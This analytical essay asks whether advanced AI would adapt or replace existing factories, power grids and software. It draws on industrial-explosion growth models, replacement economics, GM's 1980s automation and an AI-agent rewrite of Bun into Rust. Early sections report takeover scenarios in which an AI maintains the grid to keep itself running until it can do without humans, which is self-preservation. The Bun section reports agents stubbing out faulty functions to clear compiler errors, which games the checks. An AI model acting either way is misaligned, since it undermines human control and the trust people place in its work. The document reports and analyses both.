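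Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what form advanced AI will take. He describes a large collection of services that each perform a task, rather than a single agent with its own plans. Together these services could eventually do everything people can do, including develop new services. In the meantime they bring "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks". A hospital might buy one service to read scans and another to draft discharge letters, and fit each into the work it already does.

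But Drexler counts design and planning among the services that AI could provide, so the hospital's managers could also order a plan for replacing the whole hospital. He says more about who would choose than about what they would choose. The buyers would still be people, with the same budgets, staff and legal duties that slow them down now.

If an AI were free to choose, we could infer little about its choice from how slowly people adopt new technology. A hospital may keep a bad records system for years because its departments can't agree on a new one, but an AI with full authority wouldn't need their agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that AI will have such authority, since they expect people to remain in control and think that firms and regulators have good reasons to limit what AI does unsupervised. How quickly offices adopt chatbots can't settle that disagreement.

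Even an AI that answered to nobody would face some of the delay. It could skip licence applications and staff consultations, but it couldn't observe a drug's five-year effects in less than five years. To protect its own electricity supply, it would also have to test a new power station for faults, as regulators now demand, and keep the old one running until it had finished.

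## The case that AI would use existing systems first and outgrow them

On this view, an AI would adapt existing systems first and build new ones later. The AI, or the people directing it, would start with the factories, grids and workers already there, because nothing else would be available, and use them to build new capacity alongside the old. If the new capacity grew fast enough, the old would become a small part of the total, even if nobody decided to demolish it. For example, an AI could depend on today's power stations in its first years, and most power stations could still eventually be new.

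### Starting with what people have built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they guess that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had developed a more advanced way of making things. It could run on existing computers instead of creating its own supply chain for them, and use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories.

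That is a good reason to expect an AI to start with existing systems, since building everything from scratch would take longer. How long the AI would need them remains uncertain.

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories or partner with their owners. It would convert the factories to make robots, because cars and robots use similar parts and materials. The robots, including mining and construction machines, would then build more factories. Until there were enough robots, the company would pay millions of people to do the work, with an AI watching through each worker's phone and explaining which part goes where. Kokotajlo therefore expects the company to modify existing factories first, then use the robots they produce to build new ones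 alongside them.

An AI with aims of its own would have a further reason to look after existing systems. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin points out that an AI depends on a constant supply of electricity and a few data centres. It needs people to keep these running until robots can take over. Turchin expects the early robots to include humanoids, because they would have to operate machinery built for people. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore maintain the electricity grid for as long as it relied on it, including any parts it planned to replace.

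In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, describes the point at which this dependence would end, when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. The systems would need their own mines, chip factories and power plants, and robots to operate them all. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate was 50 years.

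Lee's main reason is that physical work is scattered and full of exceptions. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong motive to train AI on this kind of work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees.

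The longer this period lasts, the less existing machinery would remain to be replaced. Over 50 years, most of today's machinery would wear out and people would renew it in the ordinary way. An AI that became self-sufficient after five years would inherit something close to the present stock.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production that begins once automated factories can build more automated factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate its speed and divide it into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

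In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could make each worker about twice as productive and better management could make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen "within a few years".

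That looks too high for so short a period. Twice as many workers won't produce twice as much unless they also have more machines and materials. Ten times the output would presumably take several times as much energy, and in a later model by Binder, the Coefficient Giving researcher, energy production takes about four years to double even with full automation. The gain from management is doubtful too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes that manufacturing plants in the most productive tenth produce at least about 50 per cent more than average from the same inputs. He estimates that AI could close only about a third of the gap between plants, because the rest reflects factors such as location and pricing. A much smaller gain would still fit the staged view, since this stage depends on using existing factories better.

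In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. The first uses American manufacturing, which has about $5.40 of physical capital for every $2.60 of value it adds in a year, so it would need roughly two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They think AI management could make this two to four times faster. The second starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But making more robots would also require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. After adjusting for that and for cheaper design and management, the estimate is about a year.

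The two methods agree, but neither is precise. The main text gives an initial doubling time of around a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Davidson and Hadshar think many of the early robots may be humanoid, with less human-shaped designs coming later. Existing capital would go into making robots before many new factories were needed. By the time they were, better robots would probably have made new factories cheaper to build.

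Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three doublings take a year each and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years and the three after that 0.75 years. After 5.25 years there would be 2⁹ = 512 times as many robots. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take only 6 years, so it has to stop at some point.

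Davidson and Hadshar place the limit in the third stage, when very small machines build things close to the limits of physics. They base their maximum speed on how fast populations of animals with brains can double. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so robots might eventually double in days or weeks. This is weak evidence about machines, because animals don't need chip factories to reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if some kind of factory or infrastructure improved more slowly than robots, it could hold everything else back.

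### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Binder's model includes factories and infrastructure as well as robots. He uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds data on each industry's equipment and buildings, replaces the human workers with robots and computers, and assumes that production methods otherwise stay the same.

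Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory makes everything it needs. To produce 1.00 a year, it needs plant worth 0.70. Each year it uses up 0.45 of its output in materials and power and 0.05 in replacing worn equipment. The remaining 0.50 can go into new plant, so the factory can grow at a rate of 0.50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.71 a year. With continuous growth, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.97 years. If people consume half the surplus, doubling takes twice as long.

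In an economy with many industries, all of them have to grow together. Machinery makers would run out of steel if they kept doubling their output and steelmakers didn't. The balance for the whole economy is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists what each industry produces, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacements for worn plant, B the plant needed for each unit of output, and g is the growth rate. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Growing at that rate requires a particular mix of industries, with far more machinery and metal than today's.

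Binder finds that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there would be no workers to staff many extra factories. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed economic theories of growth and also found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

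The yearly growth rate is sensitive to how intensively plants operate. At present operating hours, Binder's detailed tables give a rate of 0.56 a year, or a doubling about every 15 months. If plants ran at emergency levels, the rate would be 0.79 and the doubling time about ten and a half months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he also accounts for construction delays, poorer mineral deposits, and people consuming part of the output. With these included, the doubling time under emergency operation is about 2.2 years.

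One reader of that post thought advanced chips were likely to be the bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital his economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated the question in detail. Chips could still be the bottleneck, because a small industry can delay the others if they all need its product.

### Why it would start slowly

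An automated economy wouldn't start with the right mix of industries for fast growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models how the mix would change, using a simpler model with 71 industries that keeps people's consumption at its present level. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start out small compared with what fast growth requires. Energy is already a large industry and needs a lot of expensive plant, so at present operating hours its output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again.

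Running plants round the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years. Realistic construction delays and consumption bring it back up to about four or five. These times start from a working automated economy, so they exclude any years that people spend developing the robots or deciding to invest. But the economy may have shifted towards automation before then, which would shorten the change.

A new automated sector can overtake the old economy without anyone shutting the old economy down. Suppose the old economy produces 99 and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the automated sector produces 1 and doubles every year. The total grows by only 4 per cent in the first year. After five years the old economy produces 115 and the new sector 32, and after seven years they produce 122 and 128. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes the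 same effect, in which the economy's growth rate rises as automated factories make up more of it.

In Binder's similar but more careful version, the old economy invests a fixed amount in the new one each year. If it invests 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it invests only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because each halving delays the new sector by roughly one doubling time, and 130 is about seven halvings. A single large company might therefore be able to start the process without investment from the rest of the economy.

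Kokotajlo's converted car factories would matter less to the overall speed than one might expect. The American economy has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. In Binder's model, the economy can demolish this capital and use the parts elsewhere, but this saves a few months at most, even if it recovers an unrealistically large share of the capital's value. The old economy helps the new one far more in this model by continuing to work than by providing parts. Most of the old capital makes things people still need, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for building factories. A converted car factory could still supply the first robots, but the economy would then have to wait for power stations.

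### How much old plant would be left

Neither Binder nor Davidson and Hadshar give the share of today's plant in the economy that would follow, but anyone can estimate it from their growth rates. Suppose old plant loses a fraction d of its value each year. After t years, e^(−dt) of it remains. If the total amount of plant doubles every T years, it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) in the same time. Dividing the one by the other gives

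old plant's share = e^(−dt) × 2^(−t/T).

Take a wear rate of 5 per cent a year and a period of five years. Then e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, so 78 per cent of the old plant is left, however fast the economy grows. Its share of the total varies enormously:

| Growth | Doubling time | Total plant after five years | Old plant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested | 1 year | 32 times as much | 2% |
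| Half reinvested | 20 months | 8 times as much | 10% |
| Binder's slower case, with delays and consumption | 2.2 years | 4.8 times as much | 16% |
| 3 per cent a year | 23 years | 1.16 times as much | 67% |

When growth is fast, the rate at which old plant wears out makes little difference to its share of the total. In American statistics, equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent a year and structures lose 2 to 4 per cent. If the total doubled every year, old machines that lost 15 per cent a year would make up about 1.5 per cent of it after five years. If nothing wore out, their share would still be only 3 per cent, so nearly all of the fall comes from adding new plant.

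However, the five years must be counted from when the economy is already growing at the stated rate. In Binder's transition model at present operating hours, energy output reaches twice its starting level after 4.3 years, four times after 6.2 and eight times after 7.7. Power stations and transmission lines lose about 3 per cent of their value a year. If capacity grows in step with output, the original equipment would still make up about 44 per cent of the energy system after 4.3 years, 21 per cent after 6.2 and 10 per cent after 7.7. Even if everything went as Binder expects, an automated economy would depend heavily on today's grid for several years.

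The estimate covers machines and buildings. It doesn't apply to software, which doesn't wear out, or to courts and tax offices, which don't become less important just because there are more factories. Even among physical things, the systems people live with might hardly change. Binder keeps consumption at today's level in his basic case, so houses, shops and hospitals stay in service while most of the growth happens in heavy industry.

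### Old designs in new plant

New systems can also depend on an old one that makes up only a small share of total value. If fifty new factories draw their power through one old substation, the substation may be worth far less than 2 per cent of the total, but all fifty stop when it fails. The AI would have to maintain the substation until it had built another way to supply the factories.

New plant can also preserve an old design. In his basic model, Binder assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, so the new factories are of the same kinds as the old ones, except that robots and computers replace the workers. After five years of yearly doubling, 98 per cent of the plant would be new, but most of its design would be familiar, as with the railway gauge.

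The slow start makes this more likely for anything that has to connect to an existing network. The first new factories would join the electricity grid while most of its power still came from old plant, so they would use its frequency and voltages. Later factories would also have to work with the first ones. By the time the old plant had shrunk to 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent might depend on the same standards. A separate industrial zone with its own power supply could choose new standards from the beginning, but outside equipment and electricity would be harder to use there, and access to them is the attraction of starting with existing systems.

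The designs would probably change where compatibility matters less. In the third part of his series, Binder removes things that production needs only because people work there, such as offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs. He also considers equipment that is cheaper to make and wears out sooner. If output doubles every year, the economy grows more than a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion), so by the later decades the machine is too small a part of the economy for its durability to matter much. With these and other changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

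A planner free to build anything might still choose some older designs that people had abandoned. Over the past seventy years, American manufacturers have mostly saved labour by using more machinery, so they need more plant for each tonne of steel. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery. If robots made labour cheap, the 1947 mill would be the better choice for fast growth. The size of the gain from using older methods is uncertain, because he could compare only 97 of 398 industries across the decades and products have changed in ways the tables don't show.

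### What if some work still needs people?

All these growth estimates assume that AI can do essentially all the work of production. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder, and the person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder similarly writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that this forecast may be right.

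Past attempts at full automation are a reason for caution. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, General Motors was setting up a factory without workers in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1985. The robots couldn't tell one car model from another or fit the bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the factory. Those robots could barely perceive their surroundings, which is the weakness AI is best suited to fix. But most factories are still far from running without people.

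In a preliminary paper on automation, Jones and Tonetti argue that output remains limited by the tasks people still do, even when machines do most of the others. Binder agrees that this could limit growth but thinks production could increase a lot first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers.

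Binder's argument also gives a rough idea of how far the old plant's share could fall. If production stops growing at twenty times its present level, today's plant makes up at most 5 per cent of the total. If people still had to do half of all tasks, production could only double before labour ran short, and today's plant would make up almost half of the total, less whatever had worn out. So the old plant could shrink to a small share without complete automation, if few tasks still needed people and people could move to them. They might not be able to in the case of Lee's Chilean mine, which needs someone on site tonight, while the former office workers who could take the job are in other countries.

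## When replacing costs less than adapting

Even if an industrial explosion reduced today's plant to a small share of the total, someone would still have to decide whether to keep, adapt or replace each old factory. Economists have a rule for such decisions, and applying it to AI suggests that cheap construction favours replacement less than one might expect.

### The replacement rule

An owner replaces an old plant only when running it costs more than building and running a new one. The economist W. E. G. Salter applied this rule to whole industries in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960).

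Suppose three steel mills pay the same for materials but need different amounts of labour (the figures are invented). The oldest uses ten hours of labour a tonne, a middle-aged mill uses five, and a new mill uses two, but paying off the new mill's construction adds $150 a tonne. If labour costs $30 an hour, a tonne from the new mill costs 2 × 30 + 150 = $210 plus materials, and competition pushes the price down to about that total. The oldest mill spends $300 a tonne on labour, so it closes. The middle-aged mill spends $150 and stays open, even if nobody would build one like it today.

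Economists call this a vintage capital model, because each mill keeps the technology of the year it was built. In many versions, the builder can choose any mix of labour and machinery before construction but can't change it afterwards. As wages rise, the old mills close one after another, since they need the most labour.

Cheap AI labour could reverse this. At $3 an hour, a tonne would cost $30 to make at the oldest mill and $156 at a new one, so nobody would replace even the oldest. But AI would presumably make construction cheaper too. If the $150 construction cost also fell tenfold, a tonne from the new mill would cost $21 and the oldest would close. So if robots could run old mills before they could build new ones cheaply, the old mills would stay open longer.

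### Adapting against replacing

Salter's rule compares keeping a plant with replacing it. To include adaptation and switching cost, an owner can compare these two sums:

cost of adapting = A + a/r

cost of replacing = B + S + n/r

A is the one-off cost of adapting the system, B is the one-off cost of building a new one, and S is the switching cost. The yearly running cost is a for the adapted system and n for the new one. The rate r is the yearly return the owner could earn on money invested elsewhere. As in the long-horizon argument, dividing a yearly amount by r gives the equivalent single sum today. The comparison assumes that both systems do the same work and last indefinitely.

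Suppose A is 20, a is 12, B is 100, S is 30 and n is 6. Then suppose AI cuts A and B tenfold and changes nothing else.

| One-off costs | Return elsewhere | Adapting | Replacing | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 20, B = 100 | 5% | 260 | 250 | Replacing |
| A = 20, B = 100 | 20% | 80 | 160 | Adapting |
| A = 2, B = 10 | 5% | 242 | 160 | Replacing |
| A = 2, B = 10 | 20% | 62 | 70 | Adapting |
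| A = 2, B = 10 | 100% | 14 | 46 | Adapting |

Replacing is cheaper when r is below (a − n) ÷ (B + S − A), the yearly saving divided by the extra money the owner has to spend at the start. This threshold is 6 ÷ 110, or about 5.5 per cent, before the tenfold fall in construction costs and 6 ÷ 38, or about 16 per cent, after it. Cheaper construction therefore favours replacement, but the threshold rises only about threefold.

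### What cheap labour leaves behind

The reason is the switching cost. It stays at 30 while the total extra cost of replacement, which includes it, falls from 110 to 38. Even if adapting and building were both free, an owner who could earn more than 20 per cent elsewhere would still not replace the system.

AI might reduce some switching costs, such as retraining staff or reconnecting software. If S also fell tenfold, the threshold would rise to 6 ÷ 11, or about 55 per cent. Downtime is harder to reduce, because a closed factory loses its output no matter how little the builders charge.

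General Motors (GM) faced this in the 1980s when it converted two production lines that each handled 60 cars an hour, according to the Association for Manufacturing Excellence (AME). Planners allowed no more than four and a half months' downtime in any area. If a line normally ran for 16 hours a day, five days a week, stopping it for that long would mean about 94,000 fewer cars.

The losses can continue after a plant reopens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* describes an ageing Buick factory that GM gutted and retooled. For the first three months, it averaged 10 cars an hour, 64 below its capacity. The lost output was equivalent to about two and a half more months of closure. An AI that planned the work better could shorten both the closure and the slow restart. If there was room, it could also build the new plant next door and keep the old one open until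 the new one worked.

The table also assumes that AI leaves running costs unchanged. If AI cut those tenfold as well, a would be 1.2 and n would be 0.6. At a return of 5 per cent, adapting would cost 2 + 24 = 26, and replacing would cost 10 + 30 + 12 = 52. Adapting would cost half as much because a more efficient system saves little when the old one is already cheap to run. AI favours replacement most if it cuts the cost of building while energy, materials or other running costs stay high.

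### When money grows quickly elsewhere

At a return of 100 per cent, adapting is cheaper, at 14 against 46 for replacing. Investors would earn roughly that return if plant doubled every year, as in the faster of Binder's estimates. Replacing the old system would cost an extra 38 at the start and save 6 a year, while the same 38 spent on additional plant would return 38 a year.

The adapted system costs only 12 a year to run, so savings in running costs alone could not close that gap. The new system would also have to produce more. When returns are very high, it is therefore better to keep old plant and build new plant beside it, which fits the view that AI would use existing systems first and later outgrow them.

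According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Close 11 Midwest Plants, Cut 29,000 Jobs*, GM had already built replacements for several factories that made large rear-wheel-drive cars. Then oil prices fell and demand for those cars rose, so GM kept the old factories open alongside the new ones. It announced their closure only when its market share had shrunk and it had more capacity than it could use. This illustrates Salter's rule that an old plant can stay open while its output sells for more than it costs to run, even if a better plant exists.

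Keeping old plant is less attractive if it occupies something scarce. An old hydroelectric dam may stand on the only good site on a river, so the owner can't build a better dam beside it. High returns also wouldn't last for ever. If growth slowed and returns fell back to 5 per cent, the same owner would compare 242 with 160 and replace the system. On these figures, old plant would be least likely to be replaced while the economy was growing fastest, and the likelihood would rise as growth slowed.

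### The value of waiting

Falling construction costs can make it worth putting off a rebuild, as the long-horizon argument showed, and the same figures show how small a fall is enough. Suppose the owner hasn't adapted the system and it costs 14 a year to run. At a return of 5 per cent, replacing it now costs 250. If she waits, she pays 14 at the end of the year and then replaces it at the new construction cost, B′. In today's money, that comes to

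(14 + B′ + 30 + 120) ÷ 1.05.

This equals 250 when B′ is 98.5, so waiting is cheaper if B falls by more than 1.5 per cent within the year. If she waits, she earns 6.5 on the 130 she keeps invested but pays 8 more to run the old system than she would to run the new one, so the fall in B only has to cover the difference of 1.5.

If AI is about to make construction much cheaper, B could easily fall that fast. But waiting becomes less attractive as B falls. Once B is 10, waiting another year earns her only 2, and B would have to fall by another 60 per cent to justify it. If B halved every year, she would wait four years and then replace the system.

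Uncertainty is another reason to wait, as the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose B is equally likely to be 60 or 140 next year, so on average it doesn't change. If it is 60, she can replace for 210. If it is 140, replacing will cost 290, so she would adapt for 260. Waiting costs (14 + 235) ÷ 1.05, or about 237 on average, compared with 250 for replacing now. She gains by waiting because she can choose after she knows the price, and a replacement is hard to undo.

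The same caution applies to equipment that is wearing out. Adkins and Paxson, in *The After-Tax Replacement Decision under Cost and Salvage Price Uncertainty*, model an owner who doesn't know how quickly running costs will rise or how much the old machine will sell for. They find that the owner should replace the machine only if doing so adds more value than its net cost.

Unlike waiting, adapting the system can make it no longer worth replacing. If she spends 20 on adaptation today, she can't recover that money, and keeping the adapted system then costs 240, compared with 250 for replacing it. Replacing was 10 cheaper than adapting before she spent the money, but it is now 10 more expensive than keeping the adapted system, so she won't replace it unless B falls below 90. This is a small example of path dependence, and it requires neither increasing returns nor a mistake about sunk costs.

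### General Motors and its robots

The formulas take the costs as known, but GM got them badly wrong in the 1980s. According to Assembly Magazine, the company had 302 robots in 1980 and aimed to have 14,000 by the end of the decade.

The factory in Saginaw, Michigan, is a poor test of that programme. The Economist describes it as the site of GM's failed attempt to assemble cars without workers, but *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) reports that it made axles. In April 1988 its machining area was running, but its assembly area had barely reached the testing stage. The University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants* describes it as a small demonstration plant with $52 million of equipment and 42 workers over two shifts. GM built it to try out new technology, so its closure is weak evidence of whether replacing a working factory pays.

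The failures with bumpers and car models seem to have happened at GM's much larger Hamtramck assembly plant in Detroit. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) describes robots there painting one another and computers sending body parts to the wrong cars. An article in the AI Incident Database cites a 1994 book by Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White that also places GM's automation troubles at Hamtramck.

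GM tried to start afresh at Hamtramck. It demolished a 77-acre neighbourhood and spent $500 million on a plant with 260 robots. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half capacity, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*. In 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest automated plants had more workers and lower productivity than many of its American rivals' older factories.

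Meanwhile, the Monitor reported that an old GM plant at Fremont, California, managed by Toyota, had the highest productivity and quality of any plant in GM's domestic operations, with relatively little advanced technology. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*, Toyota's managers simplified job categories, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a fault. Changing how people worked in an old building did at least as well as the new machinery from which GM had expected the largest gains.

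GM also underestimated what its new plants would cost to run. In Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, the car executive Robert Lutz says that managers counted the assembly workers they removed but forgot the expensive technicians they had to hire. A small error of this kind can make the wrong option look cheaper. In the first row of the table, replacing is cheaper if the new system costs 6 a year to run. If it actually costs 7, replacing costs 270 in total and adapting is cheaper.

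At Hamtramck, GM built a replacement and then spent years adapting it. IndustryWeek reports that just removing unproven and misapplied technology improved production. Productivity rose by 65 per cent between 1986 and 1991, which the plant manager mostly credited to employee involvement.

Advanced AI might avoid some of these mistakes. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, admitted that software had been a problem, and an AI might find and fix such faults much faster than GM's technicians could. But an AI that understood factories well could also make the kind of changes Toyota made at Fremont to get more out of an old plant. Tesla, which took over the Fremont factory after Toyota left, made a similar mistake to GM's despite having better robots. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk blamed too much automation for part of the company's trouble in producing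 the Model 3.

A factory can also change a great deal gradually while it stays in business. The Economist reports that a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, now produces about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. That is average growth of nearly 9 per cent a year for 36 years. The article doesn't give the cost of the changes or the share of the original equipment that is left, so we can't tell whether a new factory would have been cheaper.

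### Buying old factories

Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 that Jeff Bezos was in talks to raise money for a fund that would buy manufacturers and bring AI into them. The talks were at an early stage, according to To Vima's *Τζεφ Μπέζος* (2026). Investor documents called the fund a "manufacturing transformation vehicle", and its targets included makers of chips, aircraft and weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Jeff Bezos raising $100 billion to bring AI to factories?* (2026).

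The plan may not have gone beyond talks. An article on factory robots from the City University of New York says Bezos "raised" the $100 billion, but the reports from March describe only talks. In June, Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reported that a related company, Prometheus, had raised $12 billion of its own. Bezos and his co-founder declined to discuss the fund. In August, KALW's *Jeff Bezos-led AI company leases warehouse in West Oakland* (2026) reported that Prometheus was moving into a warehouse that had stood empty for years. None of these reports describes the purchase of a working factory.

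Prometheus is developing AI to help engineers design and test products before production begins, not mainly to automate factories. Bezos told Axios that getting 10 per cent more thrust from an existing jet engine could take ten years, and that he wanted to make such work at least ten times faster. That speedup would lower the cost of modifying existing products as well as designing new ones.

The plan is evidence of what one investor hoped to do, but we can't infer from it whether adapting old factories would be profitable. Axios reported that the companies the fund bought would supply data to Prometheus, whose founders acknowledge that manufacturing has no equivalent of the internet's data to train on. If so, a working factory is valuable partly because it holds unwritten knowledge that a new building wouldn't have.

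The fund could also spread the cost of working out what to change. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) compared it to a private equity "rollup", in which an investor buys many companies in an industry and applies the same plan to all of them. Suppose 15 of the 20 spent on adapting a factory goes on working out the plan. If fifty similar factories shared that plan, it would cost 0.3 per factory, and the total for each would fall from 20 to 5.3. A builder of fifty identical new factories could save on design in the same way, so sharing the plan favours adaptation only if the old factories have enough in common.

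### Robots shaped like people

A humanoid robot is meant to fit into a workplace as it is. If it can climb the stairs, open the doors and use the tools that people use, its owner doesn't have to rebuild anything, and the switching cost is small.

CUNY reports that manufacturers generally prefer robots designed for a particular task, and that general-purpose humanoids are still under development. According to The Economist, there are only 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, which leaves plenty of work for some kind of robot.

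Whether a special-purpose machine or a flexible robot is cheaper depends on how often a factory repeats a job. Suppose the special-purpose machine costs $100,000 to design and install, then makes each part for $1. The robot needs no preparation but takes longer, so each part costs $11. The special-purpose machine is cheaper only if the factory makes more than 10,000 of the same part. A carmaker will pass that number quickly, but a boat-anchor manufacturer with four machinists, described in CUNY's article, might never reach it. Its manager doesn't expect to see robots walking around his workshop.

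A flexible robot doesn't have to look like a person, though. CUNY describes Trener Robotics, whose software lets existing robot arms from four large manufacturers take instructions in plain English. Path Robotics sells welding machines that adjust to differences between parts, and one of its customers, a military shipbuilder, wants them for jobs that it does only once. In a simpler example from The Economist, Foxconn took robots that had fitted the home button on iPhones and reprogrammed them to install microchips. Equipment like this makes adaptation cheaper and weakens the assumption that a plant's design is permanent once it is built.

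Humanoids do have one advantage for an owner who might want to rebuild later, because she can take them with her. Once she had spent 20 on adapting her system, she couldn't recover the money and no longer wanted to replace the system. If the 20 had bought a robot that she could use elsewhere without loss, replacing the system would cost 250 − 20 = 230, compared with 240 for keeping it, so she would still replace it. A used robot would lose some of its value, especially if new models were improving quickly. In this example, she would no longer prefer to replace the system once the robot had lost half its value.

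## What AI coding systems do with existing software

AI systems already rewrite, adapt and add to existing programs, so software is the one field where we can observe how they treat existing systems. A person usually tells the AI which of these to do, so the evidence is a better guide to what AI makes easier, and how closely it follows instructions, than to what it would choose for itself.

### The Bun rewrite

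Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's founder Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated it into Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes.

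Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code, its coding tool. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so his account describes a tool that his employer sells.

Sumner had planned to adapt the Zig code by adding structures that track memory. He estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it. He decided instead to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the rewrite.

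The old code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each data field in the program had to last, and two more agents reviewed each answer.

He tried the method on three files before using it on the rest. One agent translated each file, two looked for errors, and another corrected them. The reviewers had instructions to assume the code was wrong, and they didn't see the translating agent's reasoning.

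The first full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents were undoing one another's work. Sumner changed their instructions and divided them among four copies of the code, with up to 64 agents working at a time. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long justifications.

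The agents then worked through Bun's tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, after 11 days and about 50 automated loops of writing, reviewing and fixing, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the new code.

The AI work cost around $165,000 at list prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. In *The Pulse*, Gergely compares this with one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. On that basis, three engineers would have cost about $495,000 for a year. AI therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 3 and the time, from a year to 11 days, by a factor of about 33. In the earlier cost comparison, this means the switching cost fell much further than the cost of building. Sumner had ruled out a rewrite because it meant a year without improvements, so the time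 saved probably mattered more to him than the money.

These figures exclude Sumner's time and everything after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and the first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

### New code behind the old interface

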